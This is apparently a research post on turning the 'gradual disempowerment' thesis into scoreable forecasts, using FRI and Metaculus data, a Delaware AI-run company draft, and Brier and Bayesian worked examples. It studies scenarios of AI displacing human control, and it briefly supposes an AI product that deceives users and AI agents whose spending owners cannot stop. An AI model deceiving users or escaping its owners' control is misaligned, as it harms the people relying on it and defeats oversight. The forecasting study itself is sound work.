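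The worried experts and the sceptics barely converged. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried experts and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so poor communication doesn't seem to explain the lack of convergence.

One of the best cruxes found would, on average, close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair from the two groups. If each question closed the same share of the remaining gap, it would take about 13 equally good, unrelated questions to halve it. Real questions overlap, so the number would be higher in practice.

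The 1.2 points is small partly because two sides that expected a single question to bring them together would already disagree less. It is also an average over possible answers, so a surprising answer could have a larger effect. For at least half the people in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. But the two groups mostly cared about different questions, so an answer can change one side's view considerably without changing the other's. The worried experts wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of harmful power-seeking or lethal technology.

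The sceptics and worried experts both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The dispute over gradual disempowerment is similar, since critics accept the prospect of very capable AI but doubt that people would lose control as a result. A sceptic who expects displacement in 2450 would have no reason to reconsider that forecast in 2030 unless something dramatically surprising had happened.

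The near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes either, so a few more years of figures on labour's share of income are unlikely to settle the argument. But the study does not rule out earlier tests of gradual disempowerment. Its participants were looking for evidence about catastrophe, and there is no sign that they considered the comparisons most relevant to the 2025 paper's mechanism, such as whether governments become less responsive where they need people's work least. Sceptics who distrusted long theoretical arguments said they would respond to real-world demonstrations, and such a comparison would be one.

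### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

The largest set of live forecasts relevant to the thesis is Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which covers the US labour market up to 2035. Anyone can contribute forecasts. Five professional forecasters, chosen for their records on at least 75 scored questions, also contribute and must explain their reasoning. Metaculus publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The employment questions resolve using an annual Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, with a rule for what to do if the bureau reclassifies occupations.

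In early December 2026, forecasters expected US employment to be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. The bureau's own projections, which Metaculus treats as a baseline with little or no effect from AI, show growth of about 3% over the decade. When it launched the hub, Metaculus also published these first-round forecasts:

| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for 2035 |
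|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | 62.1% | 55.6% |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 0.99% | 6.14% |
| Unemployment among new graduates of four-year colleges | 6% | 12% |
| Fortune 500 companies with fewer than 5,000 employees | 30 | 72 |
| Output per hour of work | 2025 level | 25.2% higher |

Forecasters also expect wages to grow, poorer families' resources to keep pace with their basic needs, and richer families' resources to grow much faster.

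A fall of 6.5 points in labour's share of income would be large by historical standards, but it is smaller than the nine-point fall in Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario, where wages keep rising. The forecast 25.2% rise in productivity over ten years is about 2.3% a year, the same as the average since late 2019. So forecasters expect workers to receive a smaller share of income in an economy that AI has not yet transformed. Proponents could call this the start of relative disempowerment, but an economist could predict all of it without relying on the disempowerment thesis.

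If the forecasts are right, the most important parts of the thesis will still be untested in 2035. Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe what happens once AI has taken over human work, and a country that has lost 4% of its jobs is far from that point. The forecasts don't count against Critch's prediction of extinction, because Metaculus tells forecasters to assume a broadly stable world population. They fit poorly with Critch's view that people will mostly hand over control between 2030 and 2040, since nearly everyone who works now would still have a job in 2035.

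Another problem is that the hub's main questions don't mention AI, so a forecast of falling employment could come true because of a recession rather than AI. Metaculus has therefore asked what employment would be if GDP kept growing, and what it would be if AI stopped improving at roughly its 2026 level. The difference between the second forecast and the main one would show how much of the expected job loss forecasters attribute to further progress in AI. Metaculus plans to publish the comparison in a later update.

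### Metaculus and the 2025 paper

Deger Turan, the chief executive of Metaculus, co-wrote the 2025 paper under that affiliation. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast in May 2026, Frazier and Turan (2026) discussed the hub's forecasts and why they differ from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. Metaculus presents the hub as a resource for governments, employers and teachers, and does not describe it as a test of gradual disempowerment.

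Metaculus already hosted relevant questions before the paper came out. *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* (2024) covers 2030 and counts workers as replaced only if AI does their work from start to finish. Its median forecast was 14.1%, from 22 people, in July 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the hub's 0.5% fall in employment by 2030, unless most of the replaced workers find other jobs. *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 30% before 2030?* (2024) stood at 1% in September 2025, with 32 forecasters. The ratio is normally around 60%, so this question works well as a test for sudden mass redundancy but poorly for gradual change.

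The question closest to the gradual disempowerment thesis is *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (2024). Its five-year period begins when AGI arrives, which separates the political effects of AI from the speed of AI progress, and it concerns political institutions rather than jobs. But a measure of democracy might not detect the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which elections continue but lose their effect.

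Turan also knew of FRI's work, since McCaslin and colleagues thank him for comments and research suggestions in the August 2024 report that contains the administrative disempowerment question. When the 2025 paper appeared without any thresholds, at least one of its six authors was therefore familiar with questions of this kind and ran a website that could have hosted more of them.

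## Rewriting the claims so that they can be scored

Three claims from the debate can be turned into scoreable questions: labour's share of income will fall, limits on AI rights will be the first safeguard to weaken, and AI systems will spend more money without human approval. The third is barely a claim yet, because Kulveit and colleagues list the "scale of unsupervised AI spending" only as something to measure.

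The wording and probabilities in this table are illustrations. Neither the paper's authors nor their critics have committed themselves to any of them.

| | Labour's share | AI property rights | Unapproved AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Labour's share of output in US business outside farming | Laws letting an AI system own property to which no person is entitled, directly or through a company | Share of large US companies' purchasing, by value, that AI does with nobody approving the individual purchase |
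| Threshold | Average below 45% | One such law, in force for a year in a G20 country or US state, before another safeguard fails | At least 10% |
| Deadline | Calendar year 2035 | 31 December 2035 | Calendar year 2030 |
| Source | Bureau of Labor Statistics, figures as they stand on 31 December 2036 | Published statutes, read by three lawyers both sides choose now | Yearly audit of payment records at 200 randomly chosen companies |
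| Proponent | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 5% | 35% |

### Labour's share

The threshold is the hardest part of this question to set. On the bureau's measure, labour's share fell from 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter Popular Information. It fell by about 0.42 percentage points a year, and most of the fall came before AI could do much office work. If that trend continued, the share would be about 49% in 2035, so a threshold of 50% would probably produce a "yes" even if AI had no effect. If the share instead kept falling at the past year's pace of about 0.9 points, it would be about 45% in 2035, so a threshold of 45% tests whether the faster decline will continue for about nine more years.

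The question also has to distinguish percentages from percentage points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) lists a fall of 1.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is about 0.9 points. If the share starts at 52.7%, "a fall of 10" could mean a fall to 47.4% or to 42.7%.

Waiting until the end of 2036 allows time for revisions, which can be large. In December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, about a month after the first estimate.

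If the bureau stops publishing the series, the Commerce Department's measure could replace it. Main Street Independent reported that this measure was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. The threshold would therefore have to change in proportion, to 49.6 × 45 ÷ 52.7, or about 42.4%.

### AI property rights

A proposal in Delaware shows why a prediction about laws that let an AI system own property needs careful wording. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a new type of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, whose legally recognized manager would be an AI agent. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November 2026.

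The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that the company could hold and sell property at the agent's direction. But the company's only member, roughly its owner, would be an existing Delaware business. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), also requires that business to be able to terminate the agent, and ends the programme after 30 months. The AI system would therefore control property without owning it, and the law would not count under the table's wording. If one AI-run company could own another, the lawyers would have to follow the chain of ownership until they reached a person or found none.

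The question covers US states because American companies register with states, nearly 2.3 million of them in Delaware alone. A question about only national laws could therefore miss the most likely route. The question requires the law to last a year because a legislature might quickly repeal it, or Congress might override it. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that the chairman of the House Oversight Committee has already asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan.

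Without agreed wording for the claims, both sides could cite Delaware as evidence. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), Delaware's secretary of state and the head of the AI company Norm Ai argue that giving an AI agent a legal identity would make its conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable". Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the plan would in practice give the agent the rights of a corporation, and that companies run only by machines are a step towards human disempowerment.

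Other states are moving in the opposite direction. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). A Kentucky legislator announced another in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

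These bans are hard to count because articles about them disagree. The Regulatory Review listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026, but AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in April. Hoel and Aguirre's count of at least four bans fits the wiki's version. The table therefore uses the statutes as its source, not articles about them.

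The bans are evidence that the legal safeguard is holding, but the co-author who expected AI rights to weaken first was thinking more of control in practice than of the law. A proponent might therefore give the property question 10% and a sceptic 5%, as in the table. If no such law appeared by 2036, someone who had given the thesis a 20% chance should lower that only to about 19%.

A question about practice would be much more useful. Delaware's draft makes applicants swear that they can terminate their agents, and a regulator could check this with a yearly drill. One such question is whether, by the end of 2035, a drill will show that the owners of at least 10% of AI-run companies can't stop their system's spending within 24 hours. If the proponent put the chance of this at 50% and the sceptic at 10%, a "yes" would raise the 20% to about 56% and a "no" would lower it to about 12%. The drill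 would not show whether the owners could manage without the system.

Scoring a claim about which safeguard fails first requires defining failure for Roger's other two safeguards as well. Basic alignment might count as having failed if a major developer admitted trying for a year, without success, to stop a product from seriously deceiving its users. The safeguard against all-out war might count as having failed if a war between nuclear-armed states killed a million people. The failure with the loosest definition will tend to happen first, regardless of which safeguard is weakest. For the order to be informative, a neutral group of forecasters would have to adjust the three definitions until it gave each failure about the same chance of happening by 2035.

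### Unapproved AI spending

This question adapts the Forecasting Research Institute's question about purchasing by S&P 500 companies. The main change is that auditors would examine payment records instead of surveying chief executives. The probabilities are from AI risk experts and superforecasters who answered the original question in 2023, so they are only proxies for what the two sides here would predict.

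The auditors would need a rule for which purchases to count. They could count a purchase if an AI system chose the item, the seller or the price, and no person saw the purchase before the company paid. A monthly electricity bill wouldn't count if a person had chosen the supplier. If a manager gave an AI system a budget of $1 million a month and reviewed the spending at the end of the year, all of that spending would count. Luna, an AI agent, has managed a small San Francisco shop since April 2026, and any stock it ordered without anyone checking would also count.

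A share of all purchasing would be a better threshold than growth alone, because spending could rise a hundredfold, from $1 million to $100 million, and still be negligible in the American economy. The first audit should take place in 2027 to provide a baseline.

Delaware could eventually provide some of the data. The draft bill would require participating businesses to report regularly to the state and open their records to audit. Those records include everything the agent receives or produces, but Quinn points out that the draft would exempt many of these records from the state's freedom of information law. A short amendment requiring the state to publish each year's total spending, and how much of it a person approved, would make the programme far more useful to forecasters without exposing any one company. The businesses in a small trial would still not be typical.

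### Scoring the labour-share question

Suppose the proponent and the sceptic give the labour-share question 60% and 20%. Their Brier scores would be:

| | Share averages below 45% | Share averages 45% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Sceptic | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

Lower scores are better, so the proponent does better if the share falls below 45% and the sceptic does better if it doesn't. Neither can expect to gain by exaggerating. A proponent who believes there is a 60% chance of the share falling below 45% should expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 if they report 60%. If they claimed to be 90% sure, their expected score would rise to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

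Now take an onlooker who gives the thesis a 20% chance of being true. The onlooker treats the proponent's 60% as the chance of a "yes" if the thesis is true, and the sceptic's 20% as the chance of a "yes" if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then works as follows:

1. The chance that the thesis is true and the answer is "yes" is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
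2. The chance that the thesis is false and the answer is "yes" is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
3. The total chance of a "yes" is 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.28.
4. After a "yes", the chance that the thesis is true is 0.12 ÷ 0.28, or about 43%.

If the answer is "no", the corresponding figures are 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance that the thesis is true falls to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.64), or about 11%.

The answer to the spending question would be less informative, moving the same onlooker's estimate to about 28% or 15%, but it would arrive five years earlier.

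The calculation treats proponents as certain of the thesis, but few are. Someone who is 80% sure of it, and who puts the chance of a "yes" at 70% if it is true and 20% if it is false, would also give an overall forecast of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%. The onlooker should use the 70% instead, which would raise the result after a "yes" from 43% to about 47%. Forecasters should therefore publish both conditional probabilities along with the overall one.

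### What can go wrong

**AI never reaches the necessary level.** Kulveit and colleagues expect labour's share to collapse once AI takes over most human work. If AI progress stalls in 2028, the share will probably stay above 45%, and the proponent will get a bad score even though the claim's condition was never met.

The remedy is to forecast the trigger separately. Suppose both sides give a 50% chance that AI will do half of all paid office work by 2032, and then forecast a labour share below 45% in each case:

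| | If AI does half of office work | If it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Sceptic | 25% | 15% | 20% |

If AI does half of office work and the labour share stays at 45% or above, the onlooker's probability should fall from 20% to about 3%. If AI never does that much, the same labour share should lower it only to about 17%. Both sides would need to agree on how to measure office work and on a date after which the conditional forecast becomes void. They could also ask the same question about individual industries, since some will reach the 50% threshold long before the whole economy does.

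If both sides gave a 90% chance to labour's share falling below 50%, the outcome would not show which was right. They should therefore exchange probabilities before adopting a question, and change the threshold or drop the question if the probabilities are close.

Comparing gradual disempowerment with only one rival view may not be enough. Suppose the onlooker gives gradual disempowerment 20%, power concentration 30%, and the view that people will keep their influence 50%. Someone who expects power concentration might give a "yes" the same 60% as the proponent, while someone who expects people to keep their influence gives it 20%. The total chance of a "yes" is then 0.12 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.40. A "yes" raises the onlooker's probability for gradual disempowerment only to 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 30%, and for power concentration to 45%. Separating those two views would require another question, such as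 whether the largest shareholders can still overrule the AI systems that run their companies.

**Someone moves the threshold after the result is known.** A proponent may say that an average share of 45.4% is close enough, or a sceptic may blame measurement error for an average of 44.8%. Both sides should publish the wording and their probabilities now. They can revise their forecasts later, but the original ones should still count.

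Using several thresholds makes near misses less tempting to argue about. Suppose the share averages 46%:

| Threshold | Outcome | Proponent's forecast | Sceptic's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| Below 47.5% | Yes | 75% | 35% |
| Below 45% | No | 60% | 20% |
| Below 40% | No | 30% | 5% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.13 | 0.16 |

On the 45% threshold alone, the sceptic would have won easily, scoring 0.04 against the proponent's 0.36. Across all four thresholds, the proponent does slightly better. That result is fairer, because the share fell well below the old trend but not as far as the proponent thought most likely.

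Companies could game an indicator once it becomes a target. If a regulator told companies to keep unapproved AI spending below 10%, a company could pay a clerk to approve thousands of purchases an hour, too many to review. Auditors could detect this by planting fake invoices, with the company's permission, and counting how many the clerk rejects.

According to the economics paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can split one business among many of them. A limit on the size of each AI-run company would therefore achieve little, and the number of such companies could rise a thousandfold without any change in what AI controls. The total property they hold would be a more reliable measure.

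All three questions are about money or property, because those are the easiest things to count. None measures whether elections still change policy, which is much closer to the centre of the thesis. Researchers could spend ten years refining estimates of labour's share and answer only a secondary question.

Part of the score should therefore depend on judgement. Each side could nominate six people to a panel that meets every two years and rates, from 0 to 10, how easily voters could reverse a policy that the largest AI-run companies wanted to keep. The panel would use the same written instructions each time, and forecasters would predict its average rating. The rating would be less objective than a government statistic, but the two sides could agree beforehand to give it half the weight. They should also publish each member's rating, since an average of 5 could mean everyone was unsure or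 the panel was split between high and low ratings.

### What sceptics should commit to

"People will adapt" is as hard to score as "people will eventually lose influence". If adaptation hasn't happened after twenty years of mass unemployment, a sceptic can still say it needs more time. The claim needs a date and a measure, and income alone is not enough because it would not show relative disempowerment.

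A sceptic might instead say, "If fewer than 45% of American adults have a job in any year before 2045, there is an 80% chance that both of these will be true ten years later. The poorer half of households will have at least as much income, after inflation, as in 2026. And Congress will enact at least as large a fraction of the policies that two-thirds of the public support as it did between 2000 and 2025." If either part turned out false, the sceptic's Brier score would be 0.64. Researchers would first have to compile Congress's record for 2000 to 2025, preferably before anyone knew which side it would help.

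Sceptics also need to predict some things that proponents don't expect. A sceptic who gives a 2% chance to each of twenty disasters before 2030 will probably get an excellent score, but so will a proponent who thinks the loss of influence will come later and gives the same 2%. The critics' own arguments suggest better questions:

- Davidson expects cooperation between the leading AI powers to be feasible. He could give a probability that two rival states will let each other inspect their most powerful AI systems by 2035.
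- Greenblatt expects people who save to keep roughly their share of influence. He could forecast how much of the world's corporate wealth people will still own in 2040, and how often companies will carry out shareholder votes that reduce profits.
- Roger expects people to keep the surplus that AI-run organizations produce. He could say what fraction of it would have to go to purposes no person had chosen before he changed his mind.
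- Jedlička expects resistance, possibly after a long calm. He could say how many years a country could go on automating most of its work without a major revolt or reversal before he accepted that the gradual scenarios were right.
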